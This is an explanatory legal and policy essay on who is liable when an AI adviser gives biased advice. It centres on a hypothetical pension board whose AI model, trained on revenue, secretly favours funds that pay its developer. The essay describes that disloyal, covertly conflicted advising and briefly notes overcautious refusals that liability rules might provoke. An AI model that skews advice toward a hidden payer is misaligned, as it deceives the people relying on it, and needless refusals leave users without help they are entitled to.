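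Ayres and Balkin take two techniques from existing law. A court can ascribe an intention, which for an AI would mean presuming that it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or a court can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Where the law would normally require proof that a human acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI had taken reasonable care. Where human advisers must meet a higher standard, as fiduciaries must, a company that uses AI for the same work would have to meet that standard too.

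Ayres and Balkin justify this by pointing out that one important reason the law considers a defendant's actual state of mind is to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making online threats had understood how they might be taken, because it feared that a stricter rule would frighten people out of saying lawful things. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same benefit.

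Under this approach, the pension board would have to show that a reasonable developer that took fees from funds would not train a financial adviser on revenue without testing it for bias, which is fairly clearly true. The proposal is attractive for compensation because the board could win without an incriminating email or other proof that anyone meant to cheat it.

A finding that a developer was careless assigns less blame than a finding of fraud. A human consultant who commits fraud could go to prison, while the developer of an AI system would pay damages, like any maker of a faulty product. Legislators could punish carelessness as severely as fraud, but then an engineer or a company might face severe punishment for an honest mistake. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court presumes a crime requires fault when the penalties and stigma are severe. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation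 and copyright, but do not say how it would apply to a prosecution for fraud.

The argument about freedom is also incomplete, because although an AI cannot be frightened into silence, its developer can, and may respond by making it refuse useful questions. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not normally earn a speaker extra protection. Nobody excuses a malicious liar, for example, because people wanted to hear the lie. This reply works well for malicious lies but less well for honest errors, which *Counterman* was partly about protecting. Excessive caution is little worry in the pension case, though, because a rule against secretly paid recommendations would not deter anyone from giving honest advice.

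Other critics argue that AI systems can have intentions in the relevant sense. O'Keefe et al. suggest that an intention may largely consist of a plan, or a disposition to act in ways that bring about some end. A court could infer an intention from the system's instructions, the information in front of it and the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the contractor's instructions had listed the funds that paid, a court might treat the model as knowing about the payments. This would help distinguish a biased recommendation from an unlucky one. But it would not give the court a defendant, and the developer's guilt would still depend on how the court connected the model's knowledge to the company.

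Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that responsibility must always lead back to a human because AI systems lack mental states. They think this view underestimates how often courts already construct intentions from outward behaviour. The criticism seems unfair, because Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions, and both pairs ultimately hold human principals responsible. Marks makes a better objection, which is that Ayres and Balkin's proposal does not say when fiduciary standards begin to apply. The answer would decide whether the developer owed the pension board loyalty or only care.

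A standard of reasonable care also doesn't cover harm that a careful developer could not have foreseen. Developers may try to use this defence too widely by arguing that nobody could have predicted exactly how a complex system would go wrong. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this argument would misplace responsibility. That is right for the pension case, where a developer could easily foresee that training on revenue might favour funds that pay, even without knowing how the model would learn to favour them.

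### Petrin on the company's own conduct

According to Petrin, judges already do much of what Ayres and Balkin recommend. He finds that courts dealing with AI look at how the organisation designed and controlled the system, managed the risks and delegated decisions to it, and have not asked whether the system itself did wrong. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a dispute over software that screens job applicants, a US court indicated that the supplier could be liable because employers had delegated part of their hiring to its tool. A pension board that always bought what the model recommended might make a similar argument, though Petrin warns that the ruling depended on an anti-discrimination statute.

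Petrin would build on this by giving companies direct duties of care. A court would ask whether the company as a whole had behaved as it should, so the claimant would not need to identify an employee at fault. He thinks only two narrow gaps would then justify treating an AI as a legal agent. One is harm that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen. The other is a wrong that requires knowledge or intent when no person or company had it, and he counts this as a gap only if the victim cannot sue for negligence instead.

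By that test, the pension board may have no gap, since a negligence claim could recover its $400,000. The test is sensible for compensation, but it leaves out the public's interest in convicting people who cheat pension funds. Petrin also expects AI to push company law towards a system in which managers' personal fault matters very little. That would simplify claims but also remove some of the personal risk that makes human advisers careful.

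### An invented calculation of deterrence

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the chance of a penalty by the loss it would cause. If the result is smaller than the gain from cheating, a person who cares only about money will cheat. The figures here are invented.

The human consultant gains $50,000 from the secret fee and has a 10% chance of being caught. If caught, she must pay the board $400,000 and loses her licence. Without the licence, she earns $150,000 a year less for the remaining eight years of her career, which costs her another $1.2 million. Her expected penalty is 10% of $1.6 million, or $160,000, so the fee is not worth taking.

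The developer gains the same $50,000 by cheating and has the same 10% chance of losing the same claim. But it has no licence to lose, so its expected penalty is 10% of $400,000, or $40,000, which is less than its gain.

The difference comes from the licence, which accounts for three-quarters of the consultant's potential loss, and not from the developer's wealth. A $600,000 penalty would be trivial to a large company, but a 10% chance of having to pay it would still make this particular fee unprofitable.

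Now suppose the same flaw affects 1,000 pension boards and each loses $400,000. If every board has to discover the fee for itself, the developer's gain and expected penalty both grow a thousandfold, and cheating is still profitable. But one board's discovery might alert all the others. If each board has a 10% chance of discovering the fee, at least one almost certainly will.

| Who cheats | Gain | Chance of penalty | Loss if penalised | Expected penalty |
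|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant, one board | $50,000 | 10% | $1.6 million | $160,000 |
| Developer, one board | $50,000 | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer, 1,000 boards, separate discoveries | $50 million | 10% for each claim | $400 million if all succeed | $40 million |
| Developer, 1,000 boards, one discovery alerts all | $50 million | almost 100% | $400 million | about $400 million |

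In the last row, the developer has a much stronger reason to behave than the consultant did, even if the flaw is hard to find. If each board had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering the fee, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one discovered it, and the expected penalty would be about $253 million.

That result depends on every board being able to prove its claim. This is easy for a visible flaw, such as a false statement about tax, but much harder for a slight bias. Suppose the model would have recommended the fund to 200 of the 1,000 boards without the bias, but its training leads it to recommend the fund to 250. Fifty boards bought the fund because of the bias, but nobody knows which fifty. Each of the 250 can show only a 20% chance that the bias changed the advice it received, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. All 250 could lose, although the developer certainly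 harmed fifty of them. A duty of loyalty would avoid this problem, because the boards could then claim the secret fees without proving that the fees had changed anything.

The calculation also treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but the sales manager might earn a bonus from the deal this year and never pay any of the damages. O'Keefe et al. add that making a principal pay for its AI's wrongs mainly discourages wrongs that are easy to detect and trace. Such liability would do little to discourage a bias that the principal cannot see.

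Directors are among the people inside a company who may have something personal to lose. Petrin (2026), in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, argues that successful lawsuits over AI can serve as red flags that require directors to pay closer attention to the risk. But to hold directors liable in Delaware, shareholders generally have to show that they utterly failed to set up controls or consciously failed to monitor them. A board that ignored a dozen judgments about biased advice might be liable under that standard, but a board that had never heard of the problem is unlikely to be.

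Arbel and colleagues think that penalising the humans behind an AI will never be enough. They imagine a law under which only Walmart could be liable if an employee went on a murderous rampage. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but only the employee knows what he is planning, and he can prevent the murders simply by not committing them. They argue that AI agents will likewise pursue goals that no human fully knows, so the law will need ways to give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

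The comparison is less persuasive for an AI adviser, because a developer that knows its model is biased can change the model directly instead of deterring it with a penalty, while Walmart can't change a murderer that way. The argument for penalizing the AI itself is stronger when no one at the developer can tell what goal the model is pursuing. But such a penalty would also require someone to detect the wrong and work out which of many copies and subagents committed it, a problem that takes up much of the article.

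### The pension board case under each regime

The table applies each regime for advisers to the case. The second column shows whether a human consultant who took the fee would have been held legally accountable.

| Regime | Human consultant | Who is bound when an AI advises | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fiduciary duty | Yes, and the board can claim the fee | Board members and the contractor | Developer: trigger not met, as it undertook nothing for the board |
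| Investment Advisers Act | Yes | The contractor | AI: no legal person. Developer: trigger probably not met |
| Professional negligence | Yes | The contractor | Proof may be unavailable that the contractor was careless or that the bias caused the loss |
| Licensing and registration | Yes, she can lose the right to practise | The contractor and its licensed staff | AI: no legal person. Developer: trigger not met |
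| Product liability | No | Nobody | Trigger not met, because the loss is purely financial |
| Conflict-of-interest crime (section 208) | Only if the board made her a government employee | Board members, for their own interests | AI: no legal person. Developer: trigger not met |
| Procurement rules on conflicts | Her firm must answer | The contractor | Developer: trigger not met. Proof unavailable while the fee is secret |
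| Advisory-committee rules | No | Nobody | Trigger not met, because one adviser is not a committee |
| Security clearance | No | Nobody | Trigger not met, because the advice involves no secrets |
| Fraud and bribery | Yes, for fraud and possibly for bribery | The developer and the contractor | Intent missing |

In three of the rows where nobody is bound, nothing is lost, because the human consultant would not have been accountable under those regimes either. In most of the other rows the contractor is bound, so the board has someone to sue, and it may recover its $400,000 if the contractor was careless and can pay.

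The human consultant did wrong by taking the fund's money while she owed the board loyalty. In the AI case, the contractor that owed the board loyalty took no money. The developer took it, and probably owed the board no loyalty. So the board can accuse the contractor of carelessness, but no regime in the table clearly makes the developer hand over its $50,000.

If a manager at the developer had emailed the engineers telling them to favour funds that paid, knowing that the boards expected impartial advice, prosecutors would have a person who meant to deceive, and the developer could be guilty of fraud. The model's recommendation and the board's loss would be the same with or without that email.

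The contractor can also do little to prevent the harm. A careful contractor would ask the developer about payments from funds and demand a promise that there were none. But the developer's sales staff and engineers would each have only part of the answer, and the contractor could not inspect the training.

### Advantages of pursuing the developer

Several scholars think complaints like these exaggerate the difficulty. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI largely fits traditional tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. An article in Lawfare attributes much of the alarm to "technological exceptionalism", the belief that a new technology is so unusual that it needs an entirely new legal framework. These scholars have a strong case where a large developer serves many customers, because such a company, unlike a consultant, can't easily disappear after one bad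 recommendation.

The board may also find it easier to prove bias in a model than in a person. A consultant who took the fee can say she honestly preferred the fund, and nobody can test what she would have recommended without the payment. But if the developer kept the version of the model from before it was trained on revenue, an expert can put the board's question to both versions repeatedly. Suppose the old version recommends the fund in 5 runs out of 100 and the new one in 90. That is far better evidence than the 20% chance the board could show from overall numbers, and it could be enough to win.

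This only works if the developer kept the old version, someone logged the board's question and the model's instructions, and a court orders the developer to give the expert access. It will also be expensive. Slabe cites METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, on how complex and costly it is to investigate patterns of harmful behaviour. A single claim for $400,000 might not justify the expense, but 1,000 boards could share it.

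The developer's other great advantage is that it can immediately protect every board that uses a model it hosts by removing the model's bias. When a regulator takes away one consultant's licence, a different consultant can accept the same fee the next day, and the profession changes only as others hear about the case and become afraid of the same penalty. The developer cannot correct copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, which will keep recommending the fund until their owners replace them.

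## What changes to the law have been proposed, and would they work?

No existing law clearly makes the developer in the pension case give up its secret fee. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed many ways to close gaps like this one, but most were still bills or academic articles in late 2026.

### A statutory duty of loyalty

Marks and Lange derive a duty of loyalty from the way a company designs its product, so a user has to persuade a court that the design amounted to a promise. A legislature could remove that requirement by imposing the duty on every company that offers AI advice. The duty would then protect someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a severance offer, whom Lange's theory leaves out.

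The Data Care Act, which Democratic senators introduced in 2018, shows how such a duty might be worded. It would have barred online services from using people's data to benefit themselves at those people's expense if this would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The sponsors reintroduced the bill several times, but Congress did not pass it. A 2025 North Carolina bill would apply the idea to chatbots by forbidding companies to design them in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests.

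These bills protect individual users, so they would not clearly help a pension board. A statute aimed at paid recommendations could help one. It would forbid developers to take payment for recommendations without the informed consent of whoever receives the advice, and let the recipient claim any money taken without it.

Companies will object that loyalty is too vague a standard for a product that millions of people use for many purposes. It is hard to tell what serves a user's best interests when she asks about vaping or divorce, and a company that fears lawsuits may have its assistant refuse to discuss either. Legislators could answer this by banning particular kinds of disloyalty, as agency law does. A ban on secret commissions is no vaguer than most consumer law. A rule against training a model to keep users talking would be much harder to draft, because people also keep talking to an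 assistant when they find it useful.

### Fiduciary design

Companies could also design their systems to act loyally toward users without waiting for a statute. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) calls this *fiduciary design*. If a user asked about small-business loans, an assistant whose owner had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose the payment, perhaps at the top of the answer. If the conflict was serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why. It would also tell users when they were wrong, even if they then used it less.

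Erickson expects critics to say that a tool cannot owe duties, and replies that the companies behind it would owe them. Critics are also likely to complain that an assistant devoted to users' welfare would be overbearing. Erickson thinks it could still give someone information about vaping, as a good adviser would, while warning of the risks. The paper is a short provocation and does not report a test of any such system.

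This would not be hard to test. Researchers could tell a model in half of its runs that one fund pays its developer, then measure how often it recommends that fund and how often it mentions the payment. But even a model that passed would not have disclosed any payment in the pension case, because the engineers did not know which funds paid and so could not have told it. Someone at the company would have to collect that information and keep the model up to date.

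Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire, so refusing the fee that creates it is safer. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who were paid more when the estimates were higher. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

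### AI systems that obey the law

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers use the law as a standard. In the simpler version, a developer would train a system to obey the rules that would bind a human in its position, whether or not those rules apply to it. O'Keefe et al. would also amend the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

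In the cloud-contract example, an AI adviser built this way would behave as if section 208 applied to it. If it learned that its developer owned 10% of a bidder, it would decline to compare the bids, which would prevent the wrong and remove the need to find a defendant. Kolt and colleagues see some support for the approach in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which refer to the risk of an AI model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But those laws are about catastrophes and do not cover biased advice on a tender.

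The comparison with a human works badly for rules that depend on status. A human without a licence may not practise law, so a chatbot that strictly followed the rules for humans would refuse to help a tenant answer an eviction notice. Somebody therefore has to choose which laws the system follows, and which jurisdiction's. Kolt and colleagues list several possible jurisdictions, including those of the servers, the developer, the user and anyone else the system's actions may affect. If a woman in Texas asks a Californian company's chatbot about her aunt's will in Ontario, at least three sets of laws could apply.

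A developer that profits from biased advice also has no clear reason to train its model to avoid it. Kolt and colleagues do not expect good design to replace regulation, and they want rules that give outside researchers enough access to test deployed systems. O'Keefe et al. are especially concerned with high-stakes uses, such as AI agents that exercise government power. Government use is a sensible place to start, because a government can refuse to buy a system until it passes the tests, while someone using a chatbot at home can't test much.

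### Limited legal personhood

An AI system trained to obey the law would still have nothing to lose by breaking it. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving some AI agents limited legal personhood and ensuring there is money to pay for the harm they do. One model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund a slave used for business, which capped the owner's liability. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. A court could seize the money or revoke the registration, and revocation would lead other businesses to refuse to deal with the agent.

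This would help most when nobody can find the agent's owner. Leibo and colleagues admit that a punished agent might copy itself and get new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. One remedy they discuss is to record which agent created which, so a copy would inherit the original's bad reputation.

Giving an AI legal personhood could leave victims worse off if the company responsible for it is solvent. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and opponents warned that it would let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission did not take up the proposal.

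Zucca warns in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them and put little money in each. Suppose the contractor in the pension case had set up a separate AI company to advise each of 1,000 boards, with $20,000 in each company. A board that lost $400,000 could recover at most $20,000 from its adviser. One flaw in the model they share could also bankrupt all 1,000 companies at once.

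Stricter capital rules might not solve this. EU insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A failure rarer than that has little effect on how much capital a firm needs, and Zucca warns that under such a rule firms could get almost no reward for working to prevent it.

Zucca would accept limited liability for AI entities on two main conditions. The law would have to add together the liabilities of all entities under common control, and developers would have to pay for defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose. On those terms, victims would be relying on the developer's money, and the AI's own legal personality would add little.

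### Delaware's plan and the state bans

Delaware may soon run an experiment of this kind with its proposed *artificial intelligence company*, which would be run by an AI agent and have one human or corporate member. The Innovation Attorney explains in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that the company could own property and be sued. A contract the agent signed would bind the company only if the company's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. The member would be protected from the company's debts only under certain conditions.

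Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of Norm Ai, which helped to draft the plan, argue in Fortune (2026) that it would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Victims would gain little from this if the AI-run company had no money, so the plan's value to them depends largely on how much such a company must hold. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports criticism of Norm Ai's role in both writing the plan and building the system. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, the bill would also exempt from public-records requests many of the records that regulators receive. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn whether the experiment had worked.

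The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dates from June and would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber to pass. No legislator had introduced it by 19 November. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in October for documents about the draft.

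Other states are moving the opposite way. According to the law firm Orrick, at least four already deny AI legal personhood, and one of them, Tennessee, also excludes AI from the terms "human being" and "life". Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the bill's aim as outlawing the defence that "it wasn't me, the AI did it". According to Fox News, a Missouri bill would also stop AI systems from owning property or holding corporate roles. That would rule out a company like Delaware's.

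The bans close no accountability gap, since Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot failed without a ban in place. An article in The Regulatory Review objects that the bans settle the question permanently, and proposes that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. The bans aren't permanent, since a legislature can repeal its own laws, but an expiry date would force it to reconsider the question.

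### Compulsory insurance

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be liable even without fault and be required to carry insurance. They would have owed up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned.

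Insurance ensures that a victim with a valid claim gets paid. It would help the client of a small operator, or a patient whose doctor's policy excludes AI. It does not create a claim, so the pension board would still have to show that the developer was liable.

Insurers that already fear mass claims from one bad update may not want to cover AI advice. If insurance were compulsory and nobody sold it, even careful operators would have to close. American nuclear power companies face a similar problem, so they buy private cover up to a limit and share larger losses among themselves. AI developers could do the same, though insurers know much less about how often AI advice goes wrong than about most of the risks they cover.

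### Registration and a named human

An insurer also needs to know which system it is covering and who is responsible for it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a registry that ties each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check the agent's actions against its legal authority while the agent worked, and revoking that authority would act as a kill switch. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They list empirical testing of their system among the open questions.

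Dishonest operators will not register. Leibo and colleagues suggest that other agents and the suppliers of base models could refuse to serve unregistered agents. This might work for an agent that signs contracts, but an adviser only needs someone to read its advice, and few people will look up a chatbot in a registry before asking it about their tax. Anyone who looked up ChatGPT would find that OpenAI runs it, which they already know.

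A simpler rule would require an identifiable human or company to answer for every AI system. The UK's Senior Managers Regime already does something similar inside authorised financial firms by naming individual managers. Of these proposals, naming a manager most directly addresses the divided knowledge in the pension case. A manager responsible for the model's advice would have had to find out who was paying the company and how the engineers had trained the model, and could not have excused herself by saying that nobody had told her.

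Leibo and colleagues doubt that this kind of rule is enough, because the responsible person may be untraceable or may argue that she could not have foreseen what the AI would do. A large developer is easy to find, but it might name somebody junior to take the blame. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring the named person to have the power to stop a release.

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would do more than any other federal bill for people who receive bad advice. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would classify AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about its system. Even a careful developer would be liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill's definition of "design" includes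 unexpected behaviours, so a developer would struggle to argue that an unintended bias was not part of the design.

The bill also counts financial injury as harm. A man who lost his pension by following a chatbot's advice could therefore sue under it, which he could not do under the EU's product liability directive. If he blamed the chatbot's design, he would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as most American courts already require. The developer could not use its terms of service to waive his rights.

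Developers would bear most of the liability. A court would usually have to dismiss the case against an operator that had used the system as intended. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the operator could be liable in its place. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

A court could still conclude that the pension board, or a company such as Nippon, has no claim of its own, because the section of the bill that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", so the omission looks like a drafting mistake, which Congress could easily correct.

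Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that it would apply even to harm that happened before it was enacted, which may be unfair. The bill's definition of AI would also cover almost any software that makes recommendations, and critics attacked the SEC's withdrawn rule for the same breadth. One group of supporters, quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, answers that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. That is a good answer for physical injuries, but a brake manufacturer is not usually liable for its customers' purely financial losses, so the bill would treat AI developers more strictly than most manufacturers.

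The bill had not moved beyond its introduction by the end of August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Other bills in Congress

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That month Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill does not address advice, but Congress could use the same approach for fraud. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according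 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

A broader Senate proposal might leave people who take advice from AI with less protection. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that it would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". A bad pension recommendation would not count as one. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also override state AI laws. If the overridden laws included California's ban on chatbots that pose as doctors, patients would lose that protection without getting a comparable one in return.

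### Courts or legislatures?

Marks and Petrin think courts can solve many of these problems by extending existing law, and the UK taskforce believes English law already has the necessary tools. Judges can fit a rule to the facts of a case without having to predict how the technology will develop.

But courts can decide only the cases that people bring and do not settle. Megan Garcia's lawsuit produced one early ruling before the companies paid to end it. Judges also have to follow the words of a statute, so they cannot treat a chatbot as an "employee" under section 208. Nor can they create a new federal crime, a registry or an insurance scheme.

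Appeal rulings over the next few years will show how much the courts can do without new legislation. If judges in several states let people recover money they lost by following tailored advice, and broadly agree on when a company owes a duty, a statute will add little. If most such claims fail because the loss is purely financial, the case for legislation will be much stronger. To assess this, researchers would also need insurers' records of settled claims, because published judgments leave those out.

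The EU's product liability directive will provide another kind of evidence, because Britain is keeping its older rules. Researchers could compare how often people injured by AI advice receive compensation in each place, and how quickly developers correct the faults. They should also count how often chatbots refuse to answer. If chatbots in the EU start refusing questions about medicines that they still answer in Britain, and injuries do not fall, the stricter law will have deprived users of help without making them safer.

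To measure how common biased advice is, auditors would have to test models with and without a payment at stake. Counting lawsuits will not work, because few people discover that they have received biased advice. If auditors found little bias, legislators could reasonably leave the duty of loyalty to the courts. If they found a lot, the case for a statute would be strong, because courts need lawsuits to develop the law, and people who never learn that an adviser cheated them cannot sue.
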